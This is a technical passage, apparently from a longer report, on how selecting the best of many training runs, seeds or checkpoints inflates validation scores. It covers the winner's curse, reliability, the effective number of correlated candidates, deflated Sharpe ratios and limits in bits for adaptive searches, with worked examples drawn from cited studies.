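SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ke))].

Here V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across strategies, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding value of a standard normal variable, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The bracket approximates the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. It gives 1.57 for K = 10, where the exact value is 1.54, and 3.26 for K = 1,000, where the exact value is 3.24.

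The deflated Sharpe ratio then compares the chosen strategy's Sharpe ratio, SR, with this benchmark:

DSR = Φ((SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4)),

where T is the number of returns. The skewness g₃ measures how lopsided the returns are and the kurtosis g₄ how often extreme ones occur.

In an example in *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, with occasional large losses. Its deflated ratio is 0.90. Without the correction for choosing the best of 100, the same formula gives more than 0.9999 (own calculation). The paper concludes from the 0.90 that the strategy has a 10% chance of earning nothing, but this is a mistake because the deflated ratio is one minus a p-value. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists confusing a p-value with the probability that an investment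 works as one of five common errors.

The result can depend almost entirely on K. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) tried 2,304 strategies, used clustering to reduce them to 9, and reported a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.40. Treating all 2,304 as independent, with the same V, would lower it to about 0.02 (own calculation). *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) instead sets K to 545, the full number of trials in its log. For one strategy, this gives a benchmark of 0.26 per day, far above the daily Sharpe ratio of anything the paper tested.

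The count K and the variance V have to match, or an analyst can discount for correlation twice (own derivation). If every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, the part that all scores share adds nothing to the spread between candidates, so the variance the engineer observes across her thousand scores is already 1 − ρ times the full variance of one score. The winner's average lead is √(1 − ρ) E(n) full standard deviations, which equals E(n) observed standard deviations, so the observed variance goes with the full count n.

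If she observes a standard deviation of one percentage point across her thousand candidates, the best one beats their mean by 3.24 points on average, whatever ρ is. Replacing 1,000 with 56 because ρ is 0.5 would give 2.29 points, which is too low. The smaller count is correct only with the full variance, which she would see by repeating the whole search. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) relies on the similar fact that, for a convenient form of correlation between strategies, one can transform the problem back to independent strategies without changing which one comes first.

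*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* computes V from a formula for the variance of a single Sharpe ratio, so it pairs the full variance with the full count. If its trials are positively correlated, the benchmark is stricter than it needs to be. López de Prado and Lewis avoid a mismatch by combining the strategies in each group into one and computing V across the groups.

### Settings, seeds and checkpoints

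The engineer's checkpoints belong to runs, and her runs belong to hyperparameter settings. Statisticians call this a nested design. They write each score as the overall average plus three independent parts: one for the setting, one for the seed within that setting, and one for the checkpoint within that run. The variances of these parts are H, S and C, respectively.

She can estimate all three from her log of scores. The variance among the ten checkpoints of a run, averaged over all runs, estimates C. The variance among the ten run averages within a setting estimates S + C/10, because averaging ten checkpoints leaves a tenth of their variance. The variance among the ten setting averages estimates H + S/10 + C/100. She subtracts C/10 from the second variance to get S, then subtracts S/10 and C/100 from the third to get H. If she had used the same ten seeds for every setting, she would need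 another term for any effect a seed has across settings.

The variances determine the correlation between two candidates' scores. Two checkpoints of one run share a setting and a seed, so their correlation is (H + S)/(H + S + C). Candidates from different runs of the same setting have correlation H/(H + S + C), and candidates with different settings are uncorrelated. These correlations describe how scores vary across repeated searches with new settings and seeds, so they include differences in true quality as well as luck.

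Suppose settings account for 50% of the variance, seeds for 30% and checkpoints for 20%. Two candidates then have a correlation of 0.8 if they come from the same run and 0.5 if they come from different runs of the same setting. The best of the thousand candidates is about 2.85 standard deviations above the average, the same as the best of roughly 280 independent draws, or 8.1 bits (own calculation, assuming each part is normally distributed).

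Summarizing the same matrix by its average correlation gives a different answer. Most pairs of candidates have different settings and a correlation of zero, so the average is only 0.05. A thousand candidates with this correlation between every pair would be equivalent to about 740 independent draws. López de Prado and Lewis object to methods that assume one correlation for all trials because real trials come in families, and ignoring the families biases the count.

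Counting each family as one draw understates the effect of selection when the developer also chooses within families. If the engineer treated each setting as one draw and used its average score, the best of ten settings would lead by only 1.12 standard deviations (own calculation). The other 1.73 standard deviations come from picking a good seed and a good checkpoint within a setting. She would also have to decide whether to count the ten settings or the 100 runs as families, and the correlations support either choice.

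### How alike trained models are

The most detailed early measurement comes from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019). The paper examined why a decade of testing image classifiers on the same public images had produced so little overfitting, which here means choosing models whose scores are inflated by luck. It compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 models for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% expected for models with the same accuracies and independent mistakes. Given the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, this agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' mistakes (own calculation).

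Much of the agreement comes from images that are easy or hard for every model. All 66 models classified the same 27.8% of the images correctly and the same 4.7% incorrectly.

Mania and colleagues then calculated how many models someone could test while keeping a 95% chance that every measured accuracy was within one percentage point of the true value. They assumed that the person had chosen the models before seeing any results on the test images. With 50,000 test images, the ordinary union bound allows 257,397 models.

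To improve on this they introduced a similarity cover, a small set of representative models. Each model under test must have one representative with an equal or lower error rate and another with an equal or higher one, and it must agree with each of them on at least a share η of images. Let N be the size of the smallest such cover, n the number of models, s the number of test images and ε the allowed error. The probability that some measured accuracy is off by ε or more is then at most

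2N exp(−sε²/2) + 2n exp(−(sε/4) log(1 + ε/(4(1 − η)))).

The first term bounds the chance that a representative's measured accuracy is off by at least half the allowed error. The second bounds the chance that a model's error differs from its representative's by at least the other half. When models are similar, the second term is small, and the first depends on N rather than n. But the bound is too loose for real test sets. With 50,000 images, an allowed error of one percentage point and η = 0.85, the first term is 0.16N and the second is about 0.25n, so even a handful of models makes the bound exceed 1 (own calculation).

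For their numerical results, Mania and colleagues instead calculated the probabilities for pairs of models directly. At a similarity of 0.85, about four times as many models could share the test set, for a total of roughly a million. Similarity therefore reduced the effective number of models by 2 bits out of 20.

The discount is small partly because a chance error of one percentage point on 50,000 images is about 5.2 standard deviations (own calculation), and even similar models seldom make errors that large together. The method also used only pairwise agreement. Under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and that models make independent mistakes on the rest, the same measured similarity allows about 100 million models, a discount of 8.6 bits. The paper acknowledged that this assumption was not exactly true of the ImageNet models.

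They also looked at models from actual searches. In a random hyperparameter search on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, they trained 320 networks and saved ten checkpoints from each. The 1,235 checkpoints with at least 50% accuracy were again much more similar than they would be if their mistakes were independent. In an automated search over network designs, 20 random models had an average accuracy of 96.8% and agreed on 97.5% of images, which allowed 9.9 times as many models as the union bound does. For the 20 models that the search ranked highest, the figures were 96.9%, 97.6% and 12.0 times.

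The correlation is about 0.6 both where agreement is 97.5% and on ImageNet, where it is 85% (own calculation). Agreement is higher in the first case because the models are right more often. A developer who compares raw agreement between an easy test and a hard one can therefore mistake higher accuracy for more similar errors.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the seed alone on language models. It added 45 training runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. The seed determined the initial weights and the composition of the text batches, while the training data and hyperparameters stayed the same.

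Cohen's kappa measures agreement between the models' answers to multiple-choice questions, with 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. For right-or-wrong results from two equally accurate models, kappa equals the correlation ρ. Kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 training steps, when models were just beginning to give non-random answers. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, so two models with nearly the same score can still choose different answers to many of the questions.

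This kappa of 0.5 measures agreement between the chosen answers, whereas the formulas need ρ, the correlation between right-or-wrong results. Two models that pick different wrong answers disagree under kappa, although both get a zero in the engineer's table. If ρ were also 0.5, the best of ten seeds would benefit from luck about as much as the best of four or five independent candidates (own calculation).

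Checkpoints within a run became more alike as training went on. Agreement with the final checkpoint rose to about 0.5 by step 1,000, levelled off until step 10,000 and then rose again. Late checkpoints of one run therefore resemble each other more than they resemble models from other seeds, as the nested design assumes. A single variance C for all checkpoints would still describe a whole run poorly, because it would treat a checkpoint from step 1,000 like one from the end.

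Van der Wal and colleagues also found two unusual seeds, both at the largest size, by flagging models whose final accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. These were the only two runs whose training loss had spiked suddenly. A normal model with one correlation for all pairs does not account for such runs. The study also held hyperparameters fixed and tested models only up to 410 million parameters, so it does not show how similar models are across hyperparameter settings or at the far larger size of current commercial systems.

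### Agreement on other behaviour

All of these numbers describe the items used to compare the models. If a flaw depends on a phrase that appears in none of the engineer's 500 emails, her table of ones and zeros is the same whether all, one or none of the candidates have the flaw. Every formula then gives the same effective number in all three cases, although the actual number for the flaw could be anything from 1 to about 1,000, depending on how the flaw arises.

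High agreement on the validation emails might be weak evidence that candidates behave alike elsewhere. Van der Wal and colleagues also tested their language-model runs for gender bias, and the bias measures varied a lot between seeds while accuracy was mostly stable. They suggest that the variation reflects small, poor-quality tests rather than real differences in bias, so the result doesn't settle whether seeds with similar scores also behave alike.

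If the engineer suspects a particular flaw, she can write emails that would trigger it, run all her candidates on them and see whether the failures cluster by setting, by run or not at all. That would give her an estimate of m for that flaw, if it appears in some of her runs. For a flaw she hasn't thought of, her records don't justify a limit below log n.

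## Noisy validation scores and the winner's curse

The email engineer's thousand candidates average 90% on the validation emails and the best scores about 93.2%, but the company should expect it to do less well in use. Picking the highest score favours candidates that were lucky with those particular emails. A candidate's true quality is the score it would get on unlimited fresh emails from the same source. The winner's curse is how much the chosen candidate's validation score exceeds its true quality on average.

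*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) credits the idea to Harrison and March (1984) and to Smith and Winkler (2006), who called it the optimizer's curse. Cawley and Talbot (2010) described it in machine learning, where a developer who compares many models can overfit the validation data even though no model trained on that data.

### How much of the lead is real

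Write a candidate's score as Y = T + e, where T is its true quality and e is the error that comes from the particular emails. Assume that T and e are normally distributed, that they are independent of each other and across candidates, and that e averages zero. The reliability R is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality:

R = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e)).

Now measure T and Y from their averages and consider the difference T − RY. Its covariance with Y is Var(T) − R Var(Y), which is zero by the definition of R. Normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so a candidate's score carries no information about this difference. The difference therefore averages zero among winners, as it does among all candidates, and so on average

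true lead = R × measured lead.

The remaining share, 1 − R, is inflation. The result holds for any candidate the engineer picks from scores alone, including the one with the second-highest score. For the highest-scoring of n candidates, the measured lead averages E(n) standard deviations of the score, and the true lead averages √R E(n) standard deviations of true quality.

To apply this, the engineer needs to know how much of the spread in her scores is error. A model with 90% accuracy has a standard error of 1.34 points on 500 emails. Some of that error is shared by all candidates, so it doesn't affect which one wins. If the correlation between two candidates' mistakes is 0.5, half of the error variance is shared and the rest has a standard deviation of 0.95 points. Her scores have a standard deviation of one point, so about 90% of their variance is error and R is about 0.1 (own calculation).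 Only about 0.32 points of the winner's 3.24-point lead are real, and its true accuracy is about 90.3%.

### Bits spent on quality and bits spent on luck

Noise doesn't lower the limit of log n on selection, even if the scores are pure luck. Suppose all thousand candidates were equally accurate, but a rare few had memorized some leaked validation emails. Choosing the highest score could still make memorization almost a thousand times as likely as choosing at random would.

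What noise reduces is the part of the selection that bears on quality. To measure it, find the number m of candidates with exact scores that would give the same true lead, so that E(m) = √R E(n). Since E(n) is roughly √(2 log n),

log m ≈ R log n.

The same argument gives (1 − R) log n for the winner's luck, so under this rough rule the two parts add up to log n (own derivation). The mathematics is the same as for equally correlated candidates, with 1 − R in place of ρ, so the rule again underestimates the bits for quality at these sizes.

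With a larger validation set, more of the bits of selection go to quality and fewer to luck. In the table, the engineer's thousand candidates stay the same and only the number of emails changes (own calculation).

| Validation emails | Reliability | Measured lead, points | True lead, points | Equivalent exact draws | Bits on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.10 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 4 | 2.0 |
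| 5,000 | 0.53 | 1.41 | 0.74 | 66 | 6.0 |
| 50,000 | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.98 | about 630 | 9.3 |

With more emails in the validation set, the winning model has a lower validation score but higher true quality. If a flaw tends to accompany high true quality, better measurement also makes the shipped model more likely to have that flaw. A poor validation set reduces this risk somewhat, but only because the developer's search then does little to improve the model.

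The protection is weaker for rare extremes, as it was for correlated candidates. At a reliability of 0.5, choosing the best of a thousand makes a model three standard deviations above average in true quality about 76 times as likely, compared with 259 times with exact scores. For a model six standard deviations above average, the factor is about 900, close to the limit of 1,000 (own calculation), because such a model scores near the top even with average luck. A limit of R log n therefore describes the typical gain in quality but is unsuitable for rare traits.

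### Lucky seeds on CIFAR-10

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) measures how much test accuracy varies when only the seed changes. Jordan trained the same small image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of four training lengths: 0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. After 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, and the best seed scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. Some seeds passed 95%, which means they made over 10% fewer errors than the average network.

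Jordan then split the test images into two halves of 5,000, treating the first as a validation set and the second as fresh data. After short training, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other. After 64 epochs this relationship had nearly disappeared. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

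This happens because a fully trained network's mistake on one image is almost unrelated to its mistakes on the rest, once we account for some images being harder than others. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

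A network's test score is then like the average of 10,000 separate coin flips, each with its own bias. Even if every seed produced an equally good network, the flips alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 0.145 points. Jordan observed 0.149. He used the small excess to estimate how much the networks really differed. Let k be the number of test items, V the variance of the scores across networks, and v₁ to v_k the variance of the right-or-wrong result on each item across networks. He proved that

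k/(k − 1) × [V − (v₁ + … + v_k)/k²]

is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy. For 64 epochs, it gives a standard deviation of 0.033 points, so the reliability is about 0.05.

Suppose a developer trained a thousand of these networks and kept the one with the highest measured accuracy. On average, its measured accuracy would be 3.24 × 0.149, or 0.48 points, above the mean, but its true accuracy would be only 0.02 points above the mean (own calculation). The developer would report 94.90% for a network with a true accuracy of about 94.44%. Choosing the best of two or three networks using exact scores would raise true accuracy by about as much.

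The figures are not entirely consistent. With a true spread of 0.033 points, the normal model predicts that the top quarter on one half should beat the average on the other half by 0.007 points, but Jordan observed 0.02. The reliability might therefore be somewhat above 0.05, but almost all of the measured gain would still be luck.

The email engineer can apply Jordan's formula to her table of ones and zeros. She sums the variances of the columns, divides by k², subtracts the result from the variance of her scores, and rescales the difference. She then divides by the variance of her scores to get the reliability.

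For tasks with two possible answers, such as urgent or not urgent, Jordan also found that the variance due to luck is the error rate divided by 2k if the runs have class-wise calibration. Class-wise calibration means that if 30% of runs mark certain emails as urgent, then 30% of those emails are urgent. On 511 two-class tasks that Jordan built from CIFAR-10, the formula's predictions closely matched the measured spread, with an R² of 0.996.

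With an error rate of 10% and 500 emails, the predicted standard deviation is exactly one point. If the engineer trained many seeds at a single setting and their scores had a standard deviation of one point, she would have no evidence that any seed was better than another.

A tiny change at the start of training can also have nearly the same effect as a new seed. Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start of training and compared the result with an unmodified run from the same seed. After 128 epochs, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, against 5.19% for networks with different seeds. A developer who restarts a long run after a trivial change should therefore count the restarted run as another candidate, even if the seed and settings are the same.

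### When differences between runs are real

Jordan's result for fully trained image classifiers does not hold for all training. He gave two exceptions: test data that differ from the training data, and unstable training.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a particular task. Dodge and co-authors (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large, a Google language model from 2018, many times with different seeds, kept the best run and reported substantial gains on validation data. To find out whether such gains were real, Jordan fine-tuned BERT-large and the smaller BERT-base a thousand times each on MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning.

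For BERT-base, the seeds in the top 15% on the validation set beat the average on the test set by only 0.09 points. For BERT-large, validation and test scores were clearly correlated, so choosing among seeds found better models. The table gives his estimates and the reliability calculated from them.

| Training | Spread of test scores, points | Spread of true accuracy, points | Reliability on the test set |
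|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 | 0.08 |
| BERT-base on MRPC | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| BERT-large on MRPC | 2.24 | 2.08 | 0.86 |

The reliabilities for BERT are for scores on the 1,725 test items, but a developer would select using the 407 validation items. If the validation items are as hard as the test items, the reliability falls to about 0.6 for BERT-large and 0.02 for BERT-base (own calculation).

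*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) shows the same kind of instability in fine-tuning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained language models to reason in Greek and reran one configuration with three seeds, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The low-scoring run had a real fault: it left out the requested answer line on 41% of items, against 10% and 3% for the others, and its logic score fell by about 20 points. Choosing the best of the three avoids this failure, but the 0.2-point difference between the two good runs is meaningless. If one run in three failed this way, rejecting the failures would amount to only log2(3/2), or 0.58 bits, though three runs are far too few to estimate the failure rate.

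The other exception matters for models that will be used on unfamiliar inputs. Jordan trained a thousand networks on ImageNet and tested them on both ImageNet photographs and the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on the photographs and 0.257 points on the drawings. Among 50 runs, the best and worst would typically differ by more than a point on the drawings.

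Accuracy on photographs was almost unrelated to accuracy on sketches, with an R² below 0.01, so choosing a seed by its ordinary ImageNet score would barely affect performance on sketches. A developer who also looked at sketch scores would find real differences between seeds that had seemed interchangeable, and could use them to choose.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Checkpoints from one run differ in both quality and luck, which makes them harder to analyse than fully trained seeds. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested how much a developer gains by choosing among them. Their main data were 75 fine-tuning runs on mathematics and common-sense questions. The runs used language models with seven billion to fourteen billion parameters and a smaller series that began at 1.7 billion. Each run had 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints. In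 the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 points above the worst.

For each run, they split the test questions at random into two halves, chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and scored it on both. They repeated this for 200 splits. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better than the final one on the half used to choose it and 0.05 points better on the other half, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.34 for the latter.

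Both gains are relative to the final checkpoint rather than the average one, so dividing 0.05 by 1.33 would not give the reliability. If the final checkpoint was already better than average, choosing by accuracy could beat a random checkpoint and still gain nothing over keeping the last. This matters for counting bits because the base distribution in this report is a random choice of checkpoint. A developer who always keeps the final checkpoint makes no use of validation scores, even if her model is better than a random checkpoint.

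Chang and colleagues also varied the number of validation questions, this time testing the chosen checkpoints on separate questions. A larger validation set improved accuracy as follows.

| Runs | Validation questions | Improvement from the larger set, points | Gain over the final checkpoint with the larger set, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 on mathematics | 32 to about 310 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 12 on common sense | 32 to 1,024 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
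| 12 on grade-school mathematics | 32 to 1,024 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The confidence intervals for the improvements exclude zero, but those for the gains over the final checkpoint all include it. In the 60 mathematics runs, choosing a checkpoint using 32 questions probably lowered accuracy relative to the final checkpoint. The estimated loss was 0.31 points, although that interval also includes zero. The common-sense runs provide the strongest evidence that more data help, because the researchers fixed their procedure before training and their choices before the final test.

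More validation data did not fix every selection rule. Many developers keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which measures how improbable the reference answers are under the model. On the mathematics runs, checkpoints selected this way were 0.75 points worse than the final one with 32 validation questions and 0.70 points worse with the full set. A larger validation set gives a more precise estimate of the loss, but the checkpoint with the lowest loss need not be the most accurate.

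This result qualifies a recommendation in *Signal and Noise*, by Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (2025). They studied which benchmarks help developers make decisions from small training runs. For each benchmark, they divided the spread of scores between models by the fluctuation between the last few checkpoints of a run, after scaling both by the average score. They suggested replacing accuracy with a measure based on the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. On ARC Challenge, a science test, this raised the ratio from 6.6 to 44.8 for models with one billion parameters.

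Their comparison covered 25 models with different training data. If the models' scores are normally distributed and the checkpoint fluctuation counts as error, the two ratios correspond to reliabilities of about 0.65 and 0.99 (own calculation). The switch also made small models' results better predictors of how larger models would rank. But those comparisons were between training datasets, while Chang and colleagues compared checkpoints within a run. A probability-based score can be precise and useful for choosing a dataset and still lead developers to the wrong checkpoint.

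Luck with test items explains only part of the fluctuations that Heineman and colleagues measured. Accuracy on ARC Challenge varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model. Some of that variation may reflect real changes in the model, which a developer would ship with the checkpoint. On some tests, such as BoolQ, scores fluctuate a lot between checkpoints even though the error from using a finite number of questions is small. To separate luck from real change, the developer can compare checkpoints on two independent sets of questions or apply Jordan's formula to the item records.

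### Luck in the answers

Language models add another source of error because they often pick words partly at random, so the same model can score differently each time it takes the same test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the seed used while answering. They reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, and the problem was worst on AIME'24 and AMC'23, which have only 30 and 40 questions.

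If ten identical models had a standard deviation of five points on such a test, the best would score 7.7 points above their average by luck alone. Averaging ten repeats for each model would reduce this gap to 2.4 points (own calculation). Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten repeats. Repeats reduce only the randomness in the models' answers, but every repeat uses the same 30 questions, so a model whose strengths happen to match those questions keeps its advantage.

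They also found that the scores of models trained with reinforcement learning dropped significantly on newer tests such as AIME'25, and they compared this with earlier cases of overfitting to a test. Developers may have used the older test repeatedly while improving their methods, which can gradually inflate scores on it and explain part of such a drop.

### Correcting the winner's score

The simplest correction is to score the chosen model on fresh items. On 500 fresh emails, the engineer's winner would average about 90.3% instead of 93.2%, with a standard error of 1.3 points. That many emails would be enough to reveal most of the inflation but too few to confirm the real lead of 0.32 points. For the lead to be twice its standard error, she would need to compare the winner with the average of all her candidates on about 18,000 fresh emails (own calculation).

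A fresh test corrects the reported score, but the company still ships the same model, including any flaw that selection made more likely. If the engineer dislikes the new result and picks another candidate, the fresh emails become validation data.

When new data are expensive, she can split the emails she has, choosing on 250 and reporting the winner's score on the other 250. This removes the inflation from the reported score but makes the choice worse. Reliability falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and the winner's true lead falls from 0.32 to 0.24 points (own calculation). Chang and colleagues split the data repeatedly, which avoids relying on one lucky division and gives a good estimate of the average inflation. But different splits can lead to different checkpoints, so the average does not describe any single model that a developer would ship.

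Shrinkage uses all the emails for the choice and corrects the score by calculation. The engineer replaces each score by

average + R × (score − average).

For her winner this gives 90 + 0.1 × 3.24, or about 90.3%. Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged if every candidate has the same reliability, but it can change the winner when some candidates were tested more thoroughly. Suppose candidates average 90% and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of one point. One candidate scores 94% on 200 emails and another scores 93% on a separate set of 2,000. Shrinkage gives about 90.7% for the first and 92.1% for the second, so the engineer should ship the second (own calculation).

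The correction is only as good as the estimate of R. With ten independent candidates, the estimated variance of the scores has a standard error of almost half its value, and subtracting the error variance can give a negative estimate for the variance of true quality. A thousand candidates give a much better estimate if enough of them are independent. The engineer's candidates are nested within settings, and a good average for a setting is evidence about all the candidates with that setting, so she should shrink a candidate's score towards its setting's average as well as the overall average.

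Bastani and colleagues list other corrections, including methods that estimate the winner's quality given that it won. A different approach bounds the average inflation by the amount of information the choice contains about the validation data.

### Errors that more data do not remove

Splitting the data works when the errors on the two halves are independent. Bastani and colleagues showed that it can fail when a bias affects both. They studied methods for assigning people to treatments or places, where researchers often use a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under a different assignment. In a simulation of matching refugees to cities, no policy could improve employment, yet the usual evaluation method produced estimated gains of around 60%. They also constructed examples in which fitting a separate model to each half of the data did not remove the false gains.

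The engineer is in a better position because she can test each candidate directly on labelled emails. If the labels are correct and the emails are a random sample, each score is an unbiased estimate and splitting removes the inflation. But suppose another model labelled the emails and wrongly marked messages with several exclamation marks as urgent. Candidates that learned the same mistake would score well on both halves, and on fresh emails labelled by that model, however many she used. Their true quality as defined here would also be high, because the definition refers to fresh items from the same source. She would need labels from a better source to discover the problem.

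Some errors affect every candidate equally. An easy batch of emails might raise all thousand scores by one point. The ranking and the winner's lead over the average would not change, but the winner's reported accuracy would be one point too high, on top of any inflation from selection. In the email example, if candidates' mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, this common error has a standard deviation of 0.95 points. Shrinking the winner's score towards the average doesn't remove the error because the average contains it too. Fresh emails help because their common error is independent of the old one.

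The normal model also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. That is reasonable for luck with 500 emails, where a score is the average of many small results, but less reasonable for mistakes in the evaluation itself. Suppose one candidate in a hundred benefits from a leak that raises its validation score by ten points without changing its true quality. Let true quality have a standard deviation of one point, and ignore all other errors.

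With ten candidates, usually none benefits from the leak, and the winner's true lead averages 1.39 points. With a hundred, there is a 63% chance that at least one benefits and wins because of it, and the average true lead falls to 1.09 points. With a thousand, about ten benefit, and the best of those ten wins with a true lead of about 1.5 points (own calculation), compared with 3.24 points without the leak. The search uses about 6.64 of the 9.97 available bits to find a leak and 3.32 to find quality.

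Shrinking every lead by the same factor R would be wrong here, because it assumes that luck makes up the same share of a lead at every score. If errors can be any size and the probability of large errors falls off much more slowly than the probability of exceptional quality, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and the winner's true lead eventually shrinks towards zero as n grows (own derivation). A score far above the rest is then a reason to inspect the evaluation before shipping the model. In the leak example, a test on emails the candidates could not have seen would show a drop of ten points.

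## Searches in which each run depends on earlier results

The bound n P(A) holds only if the candidates follow the base distribution P on average. In an adaptive search, the engineer uses the scores of earlier runs to choose what to train next. Later candidates therefore tend to resemble earlier winners, and the probability of a flaw can rise by more than a factor of n.

Suppose a flaw occurs only at the highest of ten learning rates, where one model in a hundred has it. A model trained at one of the ten rates, chosen at random, has the flaw with probability 1/1,000. An engineer trains one model at each rate, sees that the highest rate scores best, and trains another 90 models at that rate. With 100 candidates, n P(A) is 10%. But 91 of them use the highest rate, so the chance that at least one has the flaw is 1 − 0.99^91, or 60% (own calculation).

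The count of 100 leaves out the models she would have trained if another rate had won. Each of the ten rates could have led to its own second round of 90 models, so there are 910 possible candidates including the first round. These do follow P on average, since each rate appears equally often among them. The union bound over all 910 gives a valid limit of 91%.

### Counting every branch

The same repair works for longer searches (own derivation). Suppose the search has r rounds and the developer picks one of n_i options at the end of round i, where the last pick is the model she ships. Let P be the distribution of the final model if she made every pick uniformly at random. Whatever rule she actually follows, random picks would match all of hers with probability 1/(n₁n₂…n_r), and the random search would then end with the same model. So P(A) is at least Q(A)/(n₁n₂…n_r), which means that

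Q(A) ≤ n₁n₂…n_r P(A).

The product is the number of branches the search could have taken. In bits, the limits for the rounds add up. The argument holds regardless of how the candidates within a round are correlated, and the same limit applies to the KL divergence.

If an engineer trains 100 models at once and picks one, the limit is log2 100, or 6.64 bits. If she instead trains them in ten rounds of ten, starting each later round from the weights of the previous winner, there are 10^10 branches and the limit is 33.2 bits. If the previous winner also competes in each later round, those rounds have eleven options each and the limit is 34.5 bits.

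The two figures refer to different base distributions. P describes one training run for the single batch, but for the ten rounds it describes a model trained for ten rounds with a random pick after each.

A search can come fairly close to the higher limit. Suppose a flaw appears only if a model picks up a particular small change in every one of the ten rounds. Each run has a 1/10 chance of picking up that round's change, and a model with the change always scores higher than the models without it. If the engineer picks a model at random each round, the probability of the flaw is one in ten billion. If the engineer picks the highest-scoring model, the probability is 1.4%, because each round has a 65% chance that at least one of its ten models has the change. Picking by score therefore makes the flaw about 137 million times as likely, an increase of 27.0 bits (own calculation). If the engineer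 had instead made 100 independent models, each with random picks throughout, choosing among them could have raised the probability to at most one in 100 million.

Gains in score accumulate too. Suppose each round adds an independent, normally distributed amount to a model's score, with the same standard deviation every time, and the engineer sees exact scores. The winner gains 1.54 standard deviations per round, or 15.4 after ten rounds. If the engineer picked at random instead, the standard deviation of the final scores would be √10, or 3.16, times that of a single round. Measured in this larger unit, the shipped model is 4.87 standard deviations above the average for random picks, about as far as the best of a million independent draws. The best of 100 independent draws is only 2.5 above the average (own calculation).

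Real searches can fall well below 33.2 bits because the calculation assumes that every round offers ten different options with lasting effects. If the ten candidates in each round were equivalent to three independent draws for the ten-step flaw, the limit would be 15.8 bits. If later training erased the effects of all but the last two rounds, the limit would be 6.64 bits. Improvements also tend to run out, so the candidates in later rounds differ little.

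### Inheriting weights or only settings

Bits add up across rounds for traits that one round passes on to the next. In population-based training, several models train side by side, and at intervals the software overwrites the weakest with copies of the strongest and slightly changes the copies' settings. The copies keep the weights, so an early flaw can persist to the end. With ten models and ten stages of training, the shipped model could have any of 10^10 lineages. If the changes in settings are random, the limit is again 33.2 bits (own derivation).

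An engineer who tunes by hand usually starts each run from new random weights and carries over only what she has learned about the settings. Bayesian optimization automates this by fitting a statistical model to the scores so far and using it to choose the next settings, favouring those with high predicted scores or very uncertain predictions.

When only settings carry over, three cases give much lower limits (own derivation):

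- If a flaw depends only on the seed, every new run has it with the same probability, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The limit for 100 runs is still 6.64 bits, as in a search fixed in advance.
- If the settings fully determine the flaw, the number of possible settings sets the limit. Suppose a search with random choices would end at each of 1,000 combinations equally often. No combination can become more than 1,000 times as likely, so the limit is 9.97 bits however many rounds she runs.
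- If the flaw depends on both, its probability at the worst combination is at most 1,000 times the average, and 100 runs there can multiply it by another 100. The limit is 16.6 bits, half of what inherited weights allow.

Many projects mix the two. If the company builds this year's classifier by fine-tuning the one it shipped last year, the new model starts from weights that last year's selection helped to choose. Anyone giving an estimate in bits should then state whether the base distribution starts from last year's model or from the beginning of last year's search.

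### How much the scores tell the search

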